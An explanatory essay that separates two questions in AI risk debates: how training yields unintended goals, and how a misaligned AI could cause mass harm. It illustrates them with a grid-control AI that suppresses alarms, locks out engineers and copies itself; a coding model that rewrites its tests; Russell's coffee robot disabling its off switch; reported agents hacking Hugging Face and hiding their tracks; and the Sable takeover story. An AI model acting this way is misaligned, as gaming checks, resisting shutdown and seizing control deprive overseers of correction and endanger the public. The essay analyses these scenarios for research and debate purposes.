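# How misaligned goals arise and how a misaligned AI causes catastrophe: two questions in one demand for a mechanism

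## The two questions inside a demand for a mechanism

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers argue that an advanced AI system could one day cause mass harm, meaning harm on the scale of whole societies, from very many deaths to human extinction, even though nobody built it to do so. People who doubt this often ask for the mechanism. They may be asking how training would give an AI goals that its developers did not intend, which is the origin question. Or they may grant, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI could have such goals, and ask how it would then cause mass harm, which is the route question. Answering one question does not answer the other, so a sceptic who asks about the route and hears an explanation of training can fairly complain that the question has not been answered.

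Complaints of this sort are common in the wider debate over AI risk. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Google DeepMind researcher Anca Dragan described the quarrel between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones as "really smart people essentially talking past each other". Dragan concluded that the field has to be as clear as it can about which technical paths might produce AI systems that cause harm.

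### How developers train a language model

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a neural network. It uses a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn text into a guess about what comes next. In the first stage of training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the guesses more accurate. Rohin Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, illustrate this with an unfinished sentence, "The chef cooked the", followed by a blank for the network to fill.

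A network with only this training mostly just continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a person or an automatic check gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers don't write goals into a network, because nobody knows which parameter settings would amount to, say, honesty. They choose the texts, the tasks and the scoring, and then look at how the model behaves. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes Shah's deliberately crude picture of this process. Training starts with random parameters and makes a small random change, keeps the change if the network then does better on the training task, discards it otherwise, and repeats this a vast number of times. Gradient descent is far more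 efficient, but Shah claims that any method likely to produce very capable AI will be a search of this general kind and will share its safety properties. One of those properties matters for how misaligned goals arise: the search selects networks only by their performance in training. It therefore doesn't distinguish between two networks that score equally well there, even if they would behave quite differently in a situation that the training never included.

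### What "goal" and "misaligned" mean

A goal here means an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards across situations. Having a goal in this sense doesn't imply feeling or consciousness. A chess program that reliably reaches checkmate from many different positions has checkmate as a goal. Some researchers use a stricter definition. Kenton and colleagues summarise Richard Ngo as defining a goal as a representation, inside the network, of an outcome that the network robustly evaluates as having high value. The behavioural definition leaves open whether any such representation exists.

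An AI is misaligned if its goals differ even slightly from those its developers intended. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, similarly use the word for a system that pursues unintended objectives, and they add that developers might still keep such a system under control with sufficient safety measures. In this sense, the word describes the AI and not any damage it does. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead reserve "misalignment" for cases in which an AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, with a very broad reading of "knowingly". That definition suits a paper about preventing severe harm, but it would be awkward for the question of how misaligned goals arise, because it makes harm part of the definition when whether misaligned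 AI is harmful is in dispute.

Researchers commonly name two ways training could produce a misaligned AI. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns reward because the training feedback was wrong. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. In the standard example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) repeats, a game-playing agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been.

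The word "competently" in that definition separates goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence in unfamiliar conditions, a contrast Ngo and colleagues (2022) draw in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Better planning usually fixes incompetence, but it can make goal misgeneralization worse because the system then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

### Four links from training to mass harm

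An argument that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe has to join four claims:

1. Training produces a goal that the developers did not intend.
2. That goal gives the AI a reason to act against people.
3. The AI succeeds, although people resist.
4. Mass harm follows.

Suppose a company trains an AI to run a country's electricity grid. The developers want a reliable supply, but they reward the system for the number of hours in which the control room's screens show no fault, because that is easy to count. Repairing faults clears the screens, but so does suppressing the alarms, which is often quicker. After enough training, the system reliably steers towards clear screens, whatever the state of the cables. This is specification gaming, because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing. The same goal could also have arisen through goal misgeneralization. The developers might have rewarded the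 absence of real faults, but in a simulator where every real fault happened to show up on a screen, so a network steering towards clear screens would also have collected full reward.

The company's engineers now become an obstacle, because if they inspect the substations they will find the hidden faults, restore the alarms and retrain the system. A system that steers towards clear screens over the coming years will get more of them if it locks the engineers out, even if it isn't hostile to them. Locking them out would be power-seeking, which means gaining resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with some further goal. This step rests on the general thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources.

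An AI that has a reason to lock people out still needs a way to do it. In the example, the AI already operates the switching equipment and writes the reports that the ministry reads. It changes the passwords to the control software, places copies of itself in the backup centres, and reroutes current around the stations where crews have cut the lines by hand. Each of these steps requires both ability and opportunity, and people are trying to prevent it.

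Then the neglected faults accumulate until the grid collapses in midwinter and stays down for months. Water pumps, hospitals and heating fail, and very many people die. This is mass harm, though far short of extinction. Other accounts end in disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people die.

The origin question is only how the grid system came to steer towards clear screens. The route question covers everything after that and has two parts. The motive is why the goal would lead the AI to act against people. The means is how the AI would succeed despite human resistance, on a scale large enough to matter.

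The chain can break at any step. The developers may notice the suppressed alarms in testing and change the reward. The goal may extend no further than the current shift, in which case the system gains nothing by locking out next year's inspectors. The engineers may retake the grid. Or the AI may keep control of it, but the blackout may last only an afternoon. Because each step can fail separately, evidence for one claim in the chain is weak evidence for the others. A simulator run in which the AI suppressed an alarm is evidence on the origin question, but hardly any evidence on whether engineers could retake a real grid.

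Some informed people accept part of the chain and doubt the rest. One is Shah, who heads work at Google DeepMind on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). In an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah agreed that developers might accidentally train an AI to deceive them, and thought this perhaps even likely. But he did not think the resulting goal would by default be ambitious enough to require taking over the world.

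Similar harm can also happen without a misaligned goal. If a hostile group broke in and ordered the grid AI to black out the country, that would be misuse, harm done by people who use an AI for their own ends. If the AI overloaded a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance, Shah, Irpan and colleagues, who also use a power grid as their example, would call it a mistake. Both cases can show how much damage an AI in that position could do, which helps explain how a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe but not how misaligned goals arise.

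### How researchers have divided the problem

Shah made a similar distinction in an online talk in February 2021. The talk's announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, defines a threat model as a story of how we get from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Shah's slides split the story into a development model, which explains how AGI comes about, and a risk model, which explains how AGI leads to the catastrophe.

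He then showed that well-known stories had only one of the two models. The older literature often imagined a utility maximizer, a system that selects whichever plan scores highest on some numerical measure of outcomes. This story has a risk model, since the best plan for almost any measure involves power, survival and resources. But for the question of how likely AGI is to fit that description, Shah drew a shrug and wrote "no development model!" Stories that begin from deep reinforcement learning or from language models had the opposite problem. He found both plausible as ways of reaching AGI, but he drew another shrug for the question of what would avert the risk from such networks, because these stories had no risk model. He wanted the two models to describe the same AI, and he thought the field did not yet have compelling examples of either.

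Shah's split became standard. *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference entry by Dougherty and Pfau on the Alignment Forum, where many researchers in the field publish, uses his definition. His split differs slightly from the one between origin and route, because a development model explains how a capable system comes to exist, which does not by itself explain how the system gets its goals. In the threat model Shah favoured, the development model is that networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic, and the system adapts and still has a high impact but no longer does what people want. Shah put this second step on the risk side, although part of it answers the origin question.

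A 2022 classification by eight DeepMind researchers, including Shah, comes closer. They reviewed ten published or circulating accounts of how misaligned AI might lead to existential catastrophe and sorted them in a table. The columns give the source of the misalignment: specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, or both. The rows give the path to catastrophe, which is either a misaligned system seeking power or harm from complicated interactions among many systems that society depends on and cannot easily stop.

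Every column in the row for power-seeking had an entry. Five accounts combined both sources of misalignment: those of Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Ngo, and Shah, and one of two stories by Paul Christiano. Specification gaming alone led to power-seeking in a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues explain its argument with an agent that earns reward for keeping a room at a set temperature, works out that the reward depends on the sensor's reading, and tampers with the sensor. Goal misgeneralization alone led to power-seeking in two accounts. In Nate Soares's, a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the methods for aligning it do not. In Evan Hubinger's, during training a system behaves well because doing so serves some other goal.

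The row for interacting systems contained two accounts, both under specification gaming. Andrew Critch described automated companies that compete to raise production until they have used up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In Christiano's other story, AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure until human values no longer steer society. The other two cells, for interacting systems whose misalignment comes wholly or partly from goal misgeneralization, contained question marks. The team had found no such account and said it would like to see one, but not finding one doesn't show that such a catastrophe cannot happen.

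Some placements were judgment calls. Kenton and colleagues found Christiano's story about easily measured aims ambiguous about power-seeking, and they analysed a version without power-seeking because it differed most from the other stories. The lower row also fits the four-link chain less well, since no single AI in it needs a reason to act against people. Competition between firms can lead to the harm instead.

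The team also used the divide to criticize Carlsmith's report, one of the most careful statements of the power-seeking argument. The team's first criticism was "Lack of development model", and it asked how such systems came to exist in the first place. A 2023 reply from outside the team, *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, called the table's classification inadequate because the technical causes in some of the accounts needed finer distinctions.

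The table is now mainly of historical interest, though its authors have not disowned it. One of them later wrote that they still endorsed it and used it in talks, but were unsure how likely language models were to become deceptive in the way the team's threat model required. Google DeepMind (2025) still presented specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as ways misalignment can arise. But the treatment of the rows changed when Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) moved harms from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems into a separate category, structural risks, which their paper left out of scope. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) points readers to that paper as the best statement of the team's overall vision and does not mention the table.

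## Finding out which question is being asked

Someone who says "I don't see how that would happen" may think that no company would train a grid system to steer towards clear screens, or that the engineers would restore the substations within hours. These objections need different answers, but people often don't say which one they mean. One way to find out is to ask them to assume a full answer to one of them and see whether they still object.

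### The granting test

For the grid story, a questioner could ask, "If the system did want clear screens for years to come, would you still doubt that it could cause mass deaths?" A speaker who says no was objecting only to the account of how the goal arises, while one who says yes doubts the route from the goal to catastrophe and may also doubt the goal's origin. The questioner can find all of the speaker's doubts by granting every link in the story except one, and repeating this for each link.

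| Grant that... | If the objection stands, the speaker doubts |
|---|---|
| any AI capable enough would end up with a harmful goal and succeed in acting on it | whether such AI will exist |
| such AI exists, and any far-reaching unintended goal would lead it to defeat people | origin |
| such AI exists, has an unintended goal and could defeat people | motive |
| such AI exists, has an unintended goal and has a reason to act against people | means |

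Kiel Brennan-Marquez, for example, doubts that a misaligned AI would have a motive to cause catastrophe. He argues that power-seeking agents with misaligned goals, whether species or human groups, have quite often ended up in non-catastrophic arrangements. He therefore expects an AGI to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. More evidence that training produces unintended goals shouldn't change his mind, because his argument already allows for such goals.

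The online thread *Some thoughts on messaging around alignment with respect to advanced AI systems* expresses doubt about how a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. Its writer takes the threat from misaligned AI seriously, but finds the arguments that such a system would quickly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else "magical". A fallback argument is that people could not work out in advance how a much more capable system would win, but the writer worries that this "may prove too much". The writer also doesn't treat the lack of an airtight argument as good evidence of safety.

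Some objections concern only the size of the harm. *Why misaligned AGI won't lead to mass killings* grants misalignment in its title and describes a hypothetical AGI that takes complete control of a country's military as "just another totalitarian government". Someone who fears extinction would react differently to this than someone who fears disempowerment, so the question should specify the harm.

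The grant also has to be the right size, so it should include what the AI's goal is and how far into the future that goal reaches. "Suppose the AI is misaligned" grants very little, because an AI can be slightly misaligned. Shah, for instance, could accept it and still doubt that the goal would be ambitious enough for a takeover. "Suppose it is superintelligent and out to kill us" grants too much, because anyone who accepts it has already conceded the motive and most of the means.

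Proponents can take the same test by supposing that developers could give an AI exactly the goals they intend. Someone who would still expect mass harm is worried about misuse or about interactions among many systems and organisations, and evidence about misaligned goals does not support that worry.

### Five replies about a coffee robot

Yann LeCun's side of a well-known 2019 argument shows how many doubts one person can hold at once. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote the opinion piece *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They claimed that AI never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. Other researchers challenged LeCun online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

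The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it does so, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human would switch the robot off with probability *p*, and the reward is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore optimal whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

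LeCun gave five replies, which address different links in the chain:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. This is a doubt about motive.
2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. This is a doubt about origin.
3. Only incompetent developers would leave out a way to correct the objective later. This is also about origin, but it depends partly on means, because a correction works only if the machine can't prevent it.
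4. Even a super-intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. This is a doubt about means.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing resources. This is about means too.

If LeCun had granted that a machine could end up with the wrong objective, he would have had to drop his second and third replies but could have kept the other three. He also doubted that such AI was in sight. Until someone could show a path to autonomous systems with real intelligence, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a line quoted at the top of The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). The autonomous agents of 2026 have weakened that doubt, but they don't by themselves answer his five replies.

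Russell answered only some of these doubts. On motive, he insisted that his result followed from the model as he had defined it. On how misaligned goals arise, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values, and Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, Russell took this as proof that a company could put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Russell said little about LeCun's defensive machines beyond a joke about the American gun lobby, and Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, pointed out that Russell had not explicitly responded.

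Bengio then said that the disagreement "boils down to whether we can handle the value misalignment problem". That summary covers the doubts about how misaligned goals arise, but LeCun could have given up those doubts and still maintained that the second machine would win. The summary leaves out the question of how a misaligned AI would cause catastrophe, which nobody had settled.

A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, judged that the participants hadn't significantly changed their minds and that "confusion hangs thick in the air". It attributed this to a technical point about task environments that everyone had missed. But the participants were also trying to settle several questions at once, which would have made agreement hard even if they had noticed that point.

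### Answering a different question

On an online forum, someone asked, "Why would an AI indifferent to human wellbeing decide on omnicide?" Another user recommended an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, about whether AI systems could defeat humanity. The asker called these "two very different questions," objecting that Karnofsky assumed malicious AIs and explained only how they would win.

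The asker was right, since the question was about motive and the essay was about means. Karnofsky treats the two separately. He opens his Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* by recalling his earlier argument that AI systems could defeat humanity if "for whatever reason" they were directed towards that goal. He then sets out to explain why they might be.

Another participant in the forum thought the first essay was relevant after all, because the asker was assuming that an AI would need human society and infrastructure, and Karnofsky had made a convincing case that AIs could build their own enclaves. An AI that can't run without human technicians has a strong reason to keep them alive, so evidence about means can remove one objection to a motive. But it doesn't supply the motive, because an AI that could do without people might still have no reason to harm them. *But why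 would the AI kill us?* does address the asker's question, since it tries to explain why a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life from Earth.

The press faced a similar problem in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before 2030. He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which is a claim about how AI could cause a catastrophe.

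Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In the post that Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* reproduces, he added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. That statement mainly concerns how misaligned goals arise. In the passages that these outlets quoted, neither man explained why a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would kill people. They were giving a warning, so the omission isn't a fault, but it left journalists to provide the explanation.

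*How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer syndicated in the Hindustan Times, observed that many people were now asking "How could that happen?" It asked more specifically how loss of control could lead to extinction, and began its answer with misalignment. It then cited laboratory research in which AI models learned power-seeking behaviour and tried to avoid being shut down. That research bears on what motives an AI might have and how they arise. The explainer also mentioned two possible means: a hidden bioweapon that an AI could trigger with a chemical spray, and an AI tricking two nuclear powers into war. It did not explain why people would fail to stop such attacks, which is what a reader who doubted that they would fail needs to know.

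### Treating a refuted attack as a refutation of misalignment

In the 2019 debate, Zador said the flaw in Russell's argument was the claim that switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that killing people is risky because they may retaliate, or may have built "protector robots" to stop other robots from killing. Russell's toy model can include this risk. If pressing the button provokes retaliation that stops the robot from fetching the coffee with probability *q*, the robot gains from pressing only when *q* is smaller than *p*. So Zador was right that killing people may not be the best plan if they can fight back.

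But Zador then said that an all-powerful robot would have many other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was "one of the things we are trying to avoid". Zador had refuted one attack but not the robot's reason to resist shutdown. He later agreed that aligning an AI's values with people's is an important, unsolved problem.

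The writer Richard Hanania argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns, and drew conclusions from this about the alignment problem. In the comments he considered most important, people objected that an AI wouldn't have to rise to world domination through normal politics, because it could simply find a way to kill everyone. Both his argument and the objection were about how a misaligned AI could cause catastrophe. Even if he was completely right, he would have shown that a misaligned AI was too weak to take over, not that developers had given it the right goals.

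The reverse mistake is to treat a plausible attack as evidence that an AI would want to carry it out. A detailed account of how a grid system could keep the engineers out gives no evidence about whether training would make the system steer towards clear screens.

### One phrase for the goal and the outcome

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, another explainer published after Coxon's resignation, described two broad paths to catastrophe: people using AI as a weapon, "or humans losing control of it". It later explained that by "doom" some people mean extinction, while others include civilisation's collapse or humanity's loss of control over society. Losing control is a cause of catastrophe in the first passage and a form of it in the second. If both senses are used, the claim that losing control leads to doom is partly true by definition.

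The Wall Street Journal explainer has the same problem. It described loss of control in terms of the AI, as systems pursuing goals that ignore or conflict with human wellbeing. But its loss-of-control risks also included an outcome for people, in which they gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer direct their own destiny. This could happen even if no AI resisted them.

The word "rogue" is also confusing. Axios used it for an AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, but then suggested that this AI might develop biological or chemical weapons "for nefarious actors". An AI that builds weapons because a terrorist asked for them is being misused and may be doing what its user wants.

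The ambiguity affects how people read evidence. Axios reported that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. That finding is mostly about what the systems can do. A reader who takes "lose control" to describe the AI's goals could wrongly conclude from it that today's systems have no unintended goals.

It helps to replace the phrase with what the speaker means. "The AI has an unintended goal" describes the system, "the AI has escaped its operators" describes an event, and "people can no longer direct their own future" describes an outcome. An AI could escape a test environment for an afternoon without doing any lasting damage to people's ability to direct their future.

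### Counting one piece of evidence for both questions

The Wall Street Journal explainer said that recent events had "validated some of the AI doomers' theories". Its main example was a swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. The explainer didn't specify which theories.

One incident can bear on both questions, but through different facts. The agents took actions nobody had authorised, which is relevant to how misaligned goals arise, although someone still has to show that an unintended goal was behind those actions. They also got past the platform's defences. This is relevant to how a misaligned AI could cause catastrophe, but breaking into one company's computers is much easier than defeating governments that know they are under attack. It is a mistake to count the unauthorised behaviour alone as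 evidence both that an AI would try to defeat people and that it could.

The laboratory research in the same explainer needs similar care. If a model tries to copy itself to another server during a test, the attempt is evidence about its behaviour, but a test that makes copying easy can't show whether the copy would survive real security measures.

Coxon made this distinction himself. He said the OpenAI agents had acted "entirely of their own accord" and called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots". But he told CNN that there was currently no risk of extinction, because today's models are "not intelligent enough to outsmart us" at the level that extinction would require.

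### A book and a reviewer that keep the questions apart

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues its case confidently, but its structure makes the argument easier to test, as Kraus (2025) shows in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. On how misaligned goals arise, the book argues that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and that it may want things quite unlike what its developers intended. A chapter called "A Cursed Problem" then argues that aligning a superintelligence is extraordinarily difficult, and compares the task to engineering space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security.

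Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate argument that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. Three chapters of their book tell the story of an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of its own parameters, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Someone who finds this story far-fetched can still assess what the book says about training, and someone who thinks developers will solve alignment can still ask whether Sable's plan would work.

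In his review, Jakub Kraus keeps the two questions separate and adds a third. He asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives. He gets from the first question to the second with the granting test, though he doesn't call it that. He argues that even if a superhuman AI were misaligned, the world might survive, because "intelligence is not the same as power".

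Most of Kraus's doubts about means do not depend on his doubts about alignment. Better security could stop Sable from stealing its parameters or reaching the laboratories, cheaper AI models could monitor it for signs of scheming, and inventing new weapons might take it a long time. Kraus also suggests that billions of other AI agents might want to prevent any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents could cooperate with each other and exclude people. Which side is right on this last point depends largely on how well developers have aligned the other agents.

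Kraus doesn't separate motive from origin as clearly. His discussion of alignment difficulty includes whether a superintelligence would want to disempower people at all. He also asks about the period before superhuman AI, and the answer affects everything else, because visible accidents could lead to better training, stricter laws or tighter security. He finds it implausible that Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and that nobody ever suspects an autonomous AI of causing the plague. Despite these weaknesses in the story, he thinks it is too early for the sceptics to declare victory, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

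### Where podcast guests part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of such disagreements on a much larger scale. They analysed interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. The models then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their results and made the final decision.

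This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Of all 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on an argument with at least one unstated premise. Guests left nearly a third of the causal claims unstated. A listener who asks for the mechanism may therefore have noticed a gap in what the speaker said, even if the speaker could easily fill it.

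To find the disagreements about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different person. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as having incompatible conclusions. Koçak and colleagues then used the models to identify where the two arguments in each pair diverged and which of those disagreements were roots, meaning they would remain even if the speakers resolved the others. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, and value judgments 11.1%. Disagreements about facts made up only 19.0%, although facts were 38.6% of the premises in these arguments.

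These guests disagreed mostly about causes and outcomes, which suggests that asking for a mechanism is a reasonable response. But knowing that a dispute is causal isn't enough to identify the question. Whether training produces bad goals is a causal question, and so is whether people could defeat an AI that had them.

Koçak and colleagues' supplementary catalogue groups the arguments about existential risk into 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic mechanisms, and gives the number of chains of reasoning that used each one. The sorting below is ours, not the study's.

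| Question | Optimistic mechanisms (chains) | Pessimistic mechanisms (chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether or when such AI will exist | 5 (17) | 1 (9) |
| Origin | 4 (12) | 2 (3) |
| Motive | 3 (5) | 0 (0) |
| Means | 7 (15) | 4 (22) |
| Several of these | 1 (2) | 5 (27) |
| Something else, such as misuse or which risks deserve priority | 18 (50) | 20 (54) |

The optimists had doubts about every link. Their most common argument, made in ten chains, was that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence. In six chains, they argued that AI lacks threatening drives because people design it, which is a doubt about origin. In others, they argued that indifferent AIs would leave people alone (motive) or relied on shutdown switches and rival AIs (means).

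The pessimists seldom explained separately how misaligned goals arise. Their most common mechanism, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, begins with a vastly capable AI that already pursues goals at odds with human welfare, and continues through self-preservation and resource acquisition to extinction. The closest it comes to explaining the origin of those goals is the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans, but that doesn't explain why training would produce one of them. The catalogue compresses long conversations into a few lines, so some of these guests may have explained training in detail. Still, listeners had some reason to ask where the bad goals come from.

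Several entries could be classified differently. The largest, with eight chains, is an optimistic mechanism which holds that the danger is human misuse because AI systems are tools without a will of their own. The table counts it as something else, but it could be counted as a doubt about origin, which would make origin the optimists' most common target. Another entry describes one guest's complaint that proponents, when asked for the mechanism of AI doom, "make something up without evidence", but it doesn't show whether the guest wanted to know about origin or route.

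In this study, language models extracted the arguments and inferred the unstated premises, so some of those premises may not be what the speakers had in mind. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared them with the models' summaries rather than the original interviews, so they would have missed anything the summaries distorted or left out. The study also compares people who may never have spoken to each other, and who might have dropped some of their objections if they had. One host chose the guests for long conversations about technology, so the proportions may not hold for AI researchers in general or for the public.

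## Judging an account of how misaligned goals arise

The pessimists' most common argument on Lex Fridman's podcast began with an AI that already had bad goals. Supplying the missing step takes more than a story in which training goes wrong, because the story may rely on a training method nobody uses, or may explain one bad output and nothing more. Four tests help in judging it:

1. Does the account start from training methods that developers use?
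2. Does it produce a goal, rather than a passing error?
3. Does the goal hold across situations, including ones that training did not cover?
4. Does the goal survive attempts to correct it?

In the grid example, the company would have to score the system on clear screens, or something like them. One suppressed alarm during a storm could be a mistake, so the system would have to suppress alarms reliably, and find another method when the usual one failed. It would have to do this at substations it had never operated, and keep steering towards clear screens after the engineers had retrained it.

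The same tests apply to optimistic accounts. Someone who says developers will simply train an AI to be helpful is also claiming that current methods produce a particular goal, that the goal will hold in new situations, and that later training won't undo it.

### How training can teach the wrong thing

Specification gaming begins when developers can't score what they want, so they score a stand-in. A company that wants working software may reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. The model tries many approaches, and in one attempt it rewrites the checks so that any program passes. That attempt earns full reward, so gradient descent makes the model more likely to rewrite the checks again, and each success strengthens the habit.

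At this point the model may have only a habit. It has a goal if training has taught it something more general, such as making the checker report success by any available means. A developer could find out by locking the file that contains the checks. A model with only the habit would fail or go back to honest programming, while a model with the goal would look for another way to fool the checker.

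In goal misgeneralization, as in the grid company's simulator, another outcome always accompanies the intended one in training, so rewarding one also rewards the other. Gradient descent tends to settle on whichever is easier to learn, and nobody notices until one outcome occurs without the other.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical way to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. A model that games its specification still scores well on the reward function while it misbehaves. A model with a misgeneralized goal scores badly in a new situation, because the reward function was right and the model is pursuing something else.

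### The CoinRun agent

The coin example mentioned earlier comes from their best-known experiment, which is five years old but shows each step clearly. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The software keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

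Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than simply to move right. To check, the researchers let it pass through the wall, and it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. This kind of agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So one training run had produced two different wrong targets, moving right for the actor and reaching the wall for the critic.

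Langosco and colleagues also offered a formal way to separate a goal from an error. They compare two explanations of the path *τ* that a system takes. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other treats it as a device *d* that follows a fixed rule:

p_agent(*τ*) = Σ_R p(*τ* | *R*) η(*R*)

p_device(*τ*) = Σ_d p(*τ* | *d*) η(*d*)

η is the weight each candidate has before anyone sees the path. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but, on average, the agent explanation makes its paths more probable than the device explanation does. In a small grid world, this method gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a system that kept travelling to where its target used to be, and 0.0674 to a system that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impossible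 in large environments, so nobody can simply run it on a modern language model.

The coin problem was easy to correct. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level. Other cases were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

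CoinRun therefore passes the first three tests only within a narrow setting. The training method was standard reinforcement learning, and the agent pursued its goal competently in levels unlike those it had trained on, but it was a tiny system that could only play one game. It fails the correction test, but only because the researchers knew to move the coin, and a developer who hadn't thought of that would have seen a perfect training score.

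### Broad misbehaviour from insecure code

In a study reported in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security weakness. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice to harm people and calls for the end of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

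The controls matter as much as the main result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on the same sort of insecure code when it came with an educational purpose. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the effect, and what the code implied about the assistant seems to have mattered.

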